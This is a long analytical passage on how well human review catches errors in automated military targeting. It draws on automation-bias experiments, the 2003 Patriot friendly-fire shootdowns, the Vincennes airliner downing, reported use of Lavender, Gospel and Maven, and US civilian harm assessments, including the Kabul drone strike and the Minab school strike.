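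Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) applied the idea to automation in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Volunteers did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not accountable. An army that holds analysts accountable mainly for how many targets they process would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

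The evidence that accountability makes people check automation more carefully is weaker for professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied airline pilots in a simulator, telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible. The pilots may also have already felt so accountable for an aircraft that the experimenter's instructions added nothing. If so, audits would change the behaviour of experienced officers less than that of students.

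Both lines of research bear on who should review a strike afterwards. If a strike killed a farmer, the analyst who approved it is likely to defend her decision, while an independent officer is likely to judge it too harshly because of the result. If the strike seems to have succeeded, self-justification and outcome bias both favour leniency. Replacing the analyst with an independent officer would therefore help least in the apparently successful cases, which armies already have the least reason to examine.

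### Weeks of checking

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but reviewers in an operations centre work for months. Two small studies of civilian work give some idea of what the experiments leave out. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who concentrated on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark too generously, had a better experience.

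The tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's conversations over three months had more time, but they too disliked the repetitiveness, Faas and colleagues report. A feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of working as a group, which they valued. Neither study recorded how many of the AI's errors people caught, so we can't tell how many they missed because of boredom. The researchers treat dull work as a cause of poor oversight as well as a burden on staff. If they are right, a review process that is strong at first may be considerably weaker after 90 days.

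### Measuring a real reviewer

A commander cannot learn from experiments on other people what share of errors her own analysts catch, because that depends on their screens, their workload and the software's particular faults. Some airports measure how often their baggage screeners catch weapons by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. An army could similarly add old nominations known to be wrong to its analysts' queue, with a safeguard to stop any approval of these from reaching a weapon.

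Fifty planted errors would be enough to distinguish a strong check from a nominal one. If analysts rejected 30 of the 50, their true rejection rate would probably lie between about 46 and 72 per cent; if they rejected five, between about 4 and 21 per cent. The army could repeat the test late in a shift, under heavier workload, or with the software's label hidden, to find out which changes help.

Researchers could use the same recordings to compare review before a strike with review after it, which existing experiments have not done. They could give serving analysts identical files, telling a randomly chosen half that the strike is awaiting approval and the other half that it took place yesterday. Any difference in the errors the two groups found would come from what they believed about the timing. The researchers could then give some of the second group film of the result and evidence from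 the ground, to measure how much this information helps later reviewers and how often it leads them to condemn a reasonable decision.

Analysts who know that some cases are planted may look more carefully. That would improve safety, but the test results would overstate how well analysts catch errors if the army later stopped planting cases. The army can also plant only the kinds of error it has already discovered, so a test built from lorries carrying pipes would not have shown whether anyone could catch the clothing fault in Kwik's drones.

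## How human review has worked in deployed weapons and targeting systems

Armies seldom publish how many of a machine's mistakes their reviewers catch. Outsiders learn about review in combat mainly from accident inquiries, soldiers who talk to journalists, and official statements. The best-documented failures are those of the American Patriot air-defence missile, because two governments investigated them and an army psychologist had warned about the system for years.

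### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to intercept ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. They could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

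The first was a British Tornado, descending towards an air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which prompts an aircraft to identify itself electronically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

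The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile partly because of its flight path. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the aircraft matched them when it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had little other information. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and nobody in the control station could see the wider airspace.

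If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting also looked dangerous, because a real missile could have destroyed the radar and killed them. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

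It is unclear from public accounts whether the crew approved the launch or failed to stop it. According to the British summary, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. But John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, links both shootdowns to the army's use of automatic mode, in which the Patriot fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, the psychologist who had given the warnings, led the army's study of its Patriot operators after the war. The crew had one minute and saw the same symbol in either case, but doing nothing would have spared the Tornado only if the launch needed their approval.

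### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April two American F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official account of what happened next. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading towards it. Because the reports agreed, operators at all three sites grew more confident that the threat was real.

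There was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains how this could happen. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the track, because the two radars had produced the error together.

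The tactical director at the command centre then ordered the launchers brought to ready. Hawley says the director only meant to prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. The Post reports that the centre ordered two missiles launched, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better.

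The standby rule applied a lesson from the first shootdown within ten days, but it also created a new way to fire by mistake. The earlier calculation about learning from review assumed that fixes add no new faults, and this one did. The director gave a readiness order whose effect depended on a setting at the batteries. A proper approval step would have required him to decide whether to attack this track.

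A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, which gives a second chance to veto the shot. An army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't used that chance. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. In December 2004 Central Command, which ran the war, said no disciplinary action was warranted.

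### Rare errors and ignored warnings

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against real missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* puts the rate at 25 per cent because it includes a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery.

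Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, according to the Defense Science Board. That works out to only about one mistaken launch for every 20,000 flights, but because there were just nine enemy missiles to shoot at, nearly one launch in five was wrong. A crew that knew only how rarely the system confused an aircraft with a missile would have trusted an alert far too much.

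The army had reason to distrust the Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley recalls that when the army first fielded the system in 1984, it instructed units not to use that mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and it worked badly in the crowded, ambiguous airspace lower down. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. Automatic mode seemed to work, and the army came to rely on it despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. After 2003, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

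Meanwhile, the army had shortened training and put less experienced people in the control stations. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

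Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. American policy had for years required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it, and he observed that officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement. He also doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening well. But he doesn't oppose automatic fire in every case, because he thinks an operator who was too closely involved could be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack.

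After the second shootdown, Patriot crews lost the authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless the air force specifically approved. This was real pre-decision review by people with a wider view of the sky, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if one had, the rule might have led to more deaths than the two mistakes did.

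In later, more moderate reforms, the army added oversight to its chain of command for launches and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it didn't substantially lengthen the training, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The causes of such accidents take time to establish. Both governments acknowledged a more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait but gave no details while an investigation was pending. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, while the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The incident can't be used as evidence about automation until investigators establish which weapon fired.

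### A crew that misread correct data

Human judgement had failed in a different way in July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might, and fired two missiles. They had about four minutes from when the aircraft appeared on radar to when they decided to fire, several times as long as the Patriot crew had.

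*Machine Failing* traces part of the error to the screen, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to work that out themselves, in combat, by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on similar ships, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Another possibility is that the computer reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing elsewhere, without alerting anyone, so the crew asked for the airliner's altitude and got the other aircraft's.

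The official investigation put most of the blame on human error. However, the General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, had already questioned the navy's tests of Aegis. Its interviews ended in March 1988, before the disaster, so hindsight couldn't have influenced the answers. It found that crews in trials could guess the direction, timing and type of attack beforehand. The trials had therefore provided little evidence of how a crew would judge an unexpected aircraft.

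### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

No public inquiry comparable to those on the Patriot has examined Israel's targeting software. Unnamed Israeli officers have given testimony about it, and the Israeli military has issued a denial.

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony about Lavender in an article by Yuval Abraham. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, the software marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers had sweeping permission to adopt its lists and did not have to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

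One source, quoted in an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said officers typically spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly did this knowing that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. According to sources cited by Ynetnews, intelligence staff had checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90 per cent of them accurate, and the military then approved extensive use.

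If all three figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one officer could have approved the whole list in 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The 3,700 is not a count of deaths, because the military didn't necessarily approve or bomb everyone on the list, and the error rate among those it attacked could have differed from the rate in the sample.

Checking a target's sex would catch a woman wrongly placed on a list of men, but it would miss a civilian man who shared a militant's name or had similar contacts. If nine in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, the check would miss nine in ten of the errors, like the nominal check in the earlier example.

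The sampled audit, by contrast, gave commanders an error rate from cases chosen at random, which few armies are known to have. By the officers' account, though, the result became a reason to stop examining individuals closely. An error rate of one in ten is a reason to check every name closely, because about one in every ten people approved should not have been.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes their statement that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. An intelligence official cited by the NZ Herald said an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems. The IDF also told the Guardian that they attack only military targets and follow the rules on proportionality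 and precautions.

Some of this disagreement is about wording, since a database that cross-references intelligence can also produce a list of suspects that officers treat as confirmed. The military also describes its procedure, while the sources describe what they did under pressure. Both accounts of the approvals could be true, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and signs has still approved it. But the accounts conflict on whether anyone confirmed a person's status by other means before the strike, which matters most for human control.

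The sources' anonymity weakens their evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Readers can't tell how many units the sources had seen, or whether 20 seconds was typical or extreme. Fortune (2024) presented the claims as unverified reports. Abraham says in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that his sources include both whistleblowers and people who speak openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. The second group has no obvious motive to make the army look careless. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

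Gospel, a second program, mainly recommends places rather than people. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, its outputs give militants' locations and reportedly estimate civilian casualties. In press accounts, the analyst's only role is to confirm a target before a commander accepts or rejects it. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* repeats a former officer's description of the program as "a mass assassination factory". But an Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that an analyst vets each recommendation before it enters the "target bank". The military says its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

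Requiring a commander's approval after an analyst's adds protection only if the commander has something new to examine. If the analyst relies on Gospel's output and the commander relies on the analyst, faulty data would mislead both, and they can agree for the same reason the two Patriot batteries did. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza depend on faulty data and inexact approximations.

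Lack of time does little to excuse the 20-second reviews. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was coming, but a suspected militant stays on a list for days or weeks, which gives officers time to establish who he is. Another system, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family. After an alert, there might be little time to decide when to strike and check who else was in the house, but officers could confirm the man's identity beforehand. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews attributed the hurry to superiors who were "always pressuring us" for more targets.

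### Maven and language models in the Iran war

A language model, such as the Anthropic ones that American forces used in operations against Iran, could summarise intelligence reports for a targeting staff. A system like Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, could bring data about a target together on one screen. Both can shape what an approving officer knows, particularly if a fluent summary leaves out the doubts in the original reports.

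The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true even if an officer had 20 seconds to decide and saw only a summary. The Israeli military, after all, reportedly also requires an officer to approve its software's recommendations.

The pace of a campaign is the figure outsiders can most easily obtain, but it doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets either. The same number of strikes can follow careful review or almost none. Suppose a force strikes 600 targets in a day and has 30 people reviewing nominations for ten hours each. That allows half an hour for each strike. If the software had proposed 3,000 targets and the reviewers had rejected 2,400, they would have had only six minutes for each proposal but would have exercised much more control. And if half the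 targets were bases that staff had studied for years, a rapid approval on the day might be adequate for those.

Satellite pictures and video can show where a bomb fell, but not whether software nominated the target, what the officer looked at or how many other nominations the officer rejected. A disastrous strike, such as the one on a school in Minab, isn't enough by itself to establish these facts, because people also select wrong targets without AI. Without identifying any targets, the Pentagon could publish the median time per approval and the share of nominations its staff reject. The American government already publishes compliance rates for FBI searches of secretly collected messages, which are nearly as sensitive.

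### Ukrainian drones after the link is lost

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot, especially near the ground at the end of the flight. Some Ukrainian drones therefore carry software that can finish the attack. The pilot finds a vehicle through the drone's camera, decides to hit it and locks the software on to it. If the link then fails, the drone tracks the vehicle and steers into it.

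The pilot has approved this particular target, so the choice of vehicle gets pre-decision review. He has also authorised in advance whatever the drone does once he can no longer reach it. If a child runs up to the vehicle in the last three seconds, the pilot can't turn the drone away. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell either, and few people would say he lacks control because of that.

The comparison with a shell holds only while the drone pursues the vehicle that the pilot chose. If that vehicle passes behind trees and the software detects a similar one on the other side, nobody has approved the second target. When a drone is sent into an area without a communications link to attack the first tank it recognises, humans authorise the attack only in advance. How much the pilot decides depends on what engineers let the software do when it loses its target, and outsiders may find this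 hard to determine.

Losing the link also makes a strike harder to review afterward, because the pilot's video feed is the easiest record of what the drone hit. Unless another drone is watching or somebody reaches the site, a reviewer may be left with footage from before the attack, which shows only the target the pilot chose.

### What the approvals added

Lack of time accounts for only some of these failures. The Vincennes crew had minutes and accurate data, and the Israeli officers, if their accounts are right, could have had days. The Patriot crews and the Israeli officers both had little to examine except the machine's own conclusion. Another minute would have helped the Patriot crew tracking the Tornado, because the aircraft's changing path would have provided new evidence, but an officer would have gained little from another 20 seconds with the same name on the same list.

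Approval also meant less when the person giving it didn't know what it would do, as when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. The Pentagon could still have truthfully said that a human took part in every decision that killed the three airmen.

Such cases do not show that approval before a strike never works, because investigators and journalists look into the wrongful attacks that happened. When an analyst rejects a bad nomination, there is no attack to investigate, and the refusal usually stays in a classified file. The European passenger data, in which officers rejected at least five of every six matches, suggest that people can correct software on a large scale when they have separate information and permission to disagree. No public data show what share of errors reviewers caught in the Patriot, Lavender or Maven systems.

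The cases are even weaker evidence about replacing prior approval with post-hoc review, because no force in them openly gave up approval and promised to examine every strike instead. The Patriot inquiries were in addition to whatever checks the crews had made. They identified a radar fault and overly broad criteria that nobody in a control station could have diagnosed in a minute. But the army had kept the switch on automatic despite 12 years of near misses, test results and a written warning before the Tornado took off.

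## What investigations after strikes have found and missed

A civilian harm assessment is a military's inquiry into whether a strike killed or injured civilians. American forces have carried out thousands of these assessments since the early 2000s, and researchers and journalists have obtained enough of the files to judge how well the inquiries were done. The files can show how much reviewers find out after a strike, and reviewers face much the same difficulties whether a person or a program picked the target. People chose most of the targets, so the files aren't a measure of how accurate automated targeting is.

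### From an allegation to a finding

An assessment begins when somebody reports harm. The report may come from inside the military, for example from an analyst who sees a body in the rubble on video, or from a relative, a journalist or a group that tracks deaths. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an independent study required by Congress, cites a Joint Staff review which found that outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Without those reports, the military might have missed most of these casualties.

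The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes the current steps for assessing reports of civilian harm. Staff first compare the reported time and place with records of American operations. If they find no operation that could have caused the harm, they may recommend no further review. Otherwise, people who weren't directly involved in the strike assess the report. They gather video, intelligence, planning documents, social media posts and, where possible, interviews, then decide whether American forces more likely than not harmed civilians. The commander approves the finding or sends it back.

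He may also order an investigation, which takes longer. According to McNerney and colleagues, an assessment establishes what happened, and an investigation can establish why. If the military accepts that it killed someone, it can acknowledge the death, change its procedures, discipline staff or offer an ex gratia payment, which is neither required by law nor an admission of fault. Much of this goes beyond the law of war, which requires an investigation only when there is reason to suspect a violation.

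McNerney and colleagues found that the military held reports of civilian harm to a higher standard than its stated one, "more likely than not". Even an assessor who applied the stated standard perfectly could produce a total that was far too low. If 100 reports each had a 40 per cent chance of being true, she would correctly reject them all, and the official count would be zero even though about 40 of the strikes had harmed civilians. McNerney and colleagues recommended using a range of estimates instead.

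### What reviewers missed from the air

On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped one bomb on two Islamic State snipers in Mosul. It hit the right building, but more than 100 civilians died. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* recounts how 12 investigators spent several weeks on the case and found that neither the Americans nor their Iraqi partners had known that dozens of civilians were sheltering in the basement. The investigators had to inspect the ruins and speak to relatives because the aircraft's video could not show the basement.

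Few strikes are investigated thoroughly. *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, examined 228 US military investigations of reported harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators visited the site in 16 per cent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent. Some who did not visit the site met witnesses elsewhere or asked local partners for photographs. Those who did neither rarely explained why, according to Just Security, but commanders and lawyers accepted their conclusions anyway. These were the military's fuller inquiries, so the quicker assessments that became common after 2014 were unlikely to do better.

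Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA and a co-author of the McNerney study, has spent years studying the harm in Afghanistan that first assessments missed. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) describes an unpublished Pentagon study. In 90 per cent of the cases analysed, the initial assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found.

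The 90 per cent figure means that when a strike had killed civilians and troops later visited the site, the first assessment had usually missed the deaths. It doesn't mean that 90 per cent of air strikes killed civilians. In the earlier model of review, q, the share of errors that a later reviewer finds, would be about 0.1 here, no better than the nominal check. The true value across all strikes could be higher or lower, because troops didn't choose the sites at random.

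In December 2021 the New York Times published Azmat Khan's analysis of more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. By Khan's count, assessors had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the files contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, and fewer than a dozen led to condolence payments.

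Khan also visited the sites of many of these strikes. The military had blamed misidentification in only 4 per cent of the credible cases, but she found that it played a major part in 17 per cent of those she visited, and that these accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. She could not visit a random sample, so the comparison is rough. It still matters for automated targeting, because the drone also misidentified the lorry, and misidentification seems to be the cause that reviewers at a desk are most likely to overlook.

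The lack of disciplinary action is harder to interpret. An attack can kill civilians lawfully, and punishing people for every bad result would be outcome bias. But an assessor who has spoken to no witnesses would also have difficulty finding negligence. The military has disciplined people after a thorough investigation. It took administrative action against 16 service members, but charged none of them with a crime, after an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

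Outside groups generally count many more casualties than the military does. For the 2017 battle of Raqqa, the American-led coalition accepted 240 dead and wounded, while a group led by Amnesty International and Airwars estimated between 774 and 1,600, according to McNerney and colleagues. Outside groups can be wrong too, and they don't have the military's flight records, but the Amnesty and Airwars team had spent three months on the ground.

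A review can find extensive civilian harm even when no one visits the site. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, concluded that three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Its assessors worked from intelligence, imagery and public sources. They interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites, because the sites were in hostile territory. Central Command made no payments. Fifteen other reports from Yemen were still waiting for a finding in February 2026.

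Reviewers can also correct their findings years later. After a 2018 strike near El Burr in Somalia, the military admitted killing a woman and a child. The footage was kept, which made it possible to correct that count in 2025. Prompted by civil society groups, the military examined the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded that it had also killed a teenage boy, the Department of War reports.

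### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a similar car. Drone crews followed the Corolla for about eight hours. They saw the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, stop at a building they linked to Islamic State and load containers they took for explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. The missile killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children.

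The military said at first that it had stopped an imminent attack, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September the New York Times published a reconstruction based on interviews and security camera footage from Ahmadi's office, where he had filled the containers. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that the strike had been a mistake.

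Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the air force, reviewed the case and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended, among other changes, assigning someone to challenge the crew's assumptions. In December the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

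Documents that the Times later obtained show that analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and concluded within hours that children were dead. People inside the military had therefore found much of the error on the first day, but senior officers still defended the strike for more than two weeks.

The Kabul strike also shows that human approval can fail. The crews had live video and eight hours, compared with four minutes for the lorry, and no software had labelled the car. They formed a belief early and interpreted what they saw to fit it. The correction then depended on luck that most victims don't have: Ahmadi's employer had security cameras, and many reporters were in Kabul.

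### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest public account of the Pentagon's investigation is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times that relies on unnamed officials. According to the article, the missiles were two Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

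The United States has not published a death toll. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Drop Site News reporters, who spoke to teachers, parents and rescue workers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In the first week, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Stewart and Ali reported this claim for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, but could not confirm it. Iranian officials later claimed between 168 and 180 dead, and Fox News also treated that range as unconfirmed in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

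The officials told Bloomberg that some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that American forces were responsible, and a preliminary review reached that view by early March. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a command investigation under a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the attack. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had put off the final phase of its review for months.

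By September, the investigators' report had been nearly complete for several months, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still under way. Both the House and Senate versions of the defence bill contained wording to force the report's release, though the House version would only require the Pentagon to give it to a committee. The report does not appear to have been released since.

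The officials described small failures that added up. Analysts had listed the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old label stayed. In February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. That left staff less time to finalise the targets, and more than 1,000 strikes followed in the first 24 hours.

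A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had breached its duty to take all feasible steps to check whether the school was a military target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its findings are not court rulings. The Pentagon has declined to comment on the report.

### Whether software contributed at Minab

American forces used language models and Maven in the war, but that alone doesn't show that either played a part in this strike. The officials said more specifically that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected that. Staff had also used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there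 is no evidence its software was at fault.

People had labeled the school's site as military long before the war, and no published evidence shows that a program found the school or mistook it for a base. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day, but the officials did not explain how much of that selection the software did. The error they described is closest to an error of omission, which the recent military experiments didn't measure.

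The claim about over-reliance on Maven is plausible, but it comes from anonymous officials who may have had reasons to spread the blame, and nobody outside the Pentagon can check it until the report appears. Better software might have helped. One person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies. If so, the school was probably not the only site with a faulty entry.

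### The reforms of 2022 and the cuts since 2025

Reviews after strikes have changed how American forces work, although the changes often required pressure from journalists and Congress. Just Security traces the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan to press reports on botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to demands from civil society. The defence secretary ordered the plan in January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike. InterAction (2022), an alliance of aid organisations, and other groups asked the military to visit strike sites, interview survivors and reopen cases it had wrongly dismissed.

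The plan appeared in August 2022 with 11 objectives and 133 actions. It led to specialist staff in the commands, common rules for assessing harm and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and teach lessons. A December 2023 instruction required assessments even for secret operations. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly met seven objectives and partly met the other four. A database of civilian harm was due to open in October 2025.

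The best argument for reviewing strikes afterwards is that some of these changes improved the checks made before a strike. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says that Central Command added analysts of the civilian surroundings, and a "red team" that challenges assumptions, to its targeting process for one operation. Said had recommended very similar changes after the Kabul strike. Nobody has published figures showing how many lives this saved, if any. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people for the reforms, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

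In February 2025 two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision, but the department had already dismantled much of the programme. Offices stopped paying for the database, and the steering committee stopped meeting. The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine. Bloomberg's sources said that several civilian harm teams together lost roughly 90 per cent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's own team went from ten to one.

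The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law behind the programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The law remains in force, and Representative Adam Smith has accused the department of breaking it. The inspector general warned only that the department may not comply with a policy that the law requires. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way but did not agree that he needed a plan for compliance.

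The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the commander overseeing the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. According to the inspector general's report of the same day, the cancelled database was one tool that could have helped. The centre still trains people and writes guidance, but Bryant, a former official, told The Intercept (2026) in July that most of the work was "being thrown into the wind".

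The cuts alone do not explain the Minab strike. No member of the civilian harm team reviewed the school beforehand, both because so few were left and because commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials said it was unclear whether one would have prompted concerns. Someone checking the civilian surroundings might well have noticed that the school had its own website, but might also have relied on the same database.

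### What reviewing automated strikes at scale would take

Twelve people worked on the Mosul inquiry for several weeks. If that means three working weeks, investigating one strike took 180 person-days. Investigating 1,000 strikes as carefully, roughly the number American forces carried out on the first day in Iran, would take 180,000 person-days, or 800 people working for a year.

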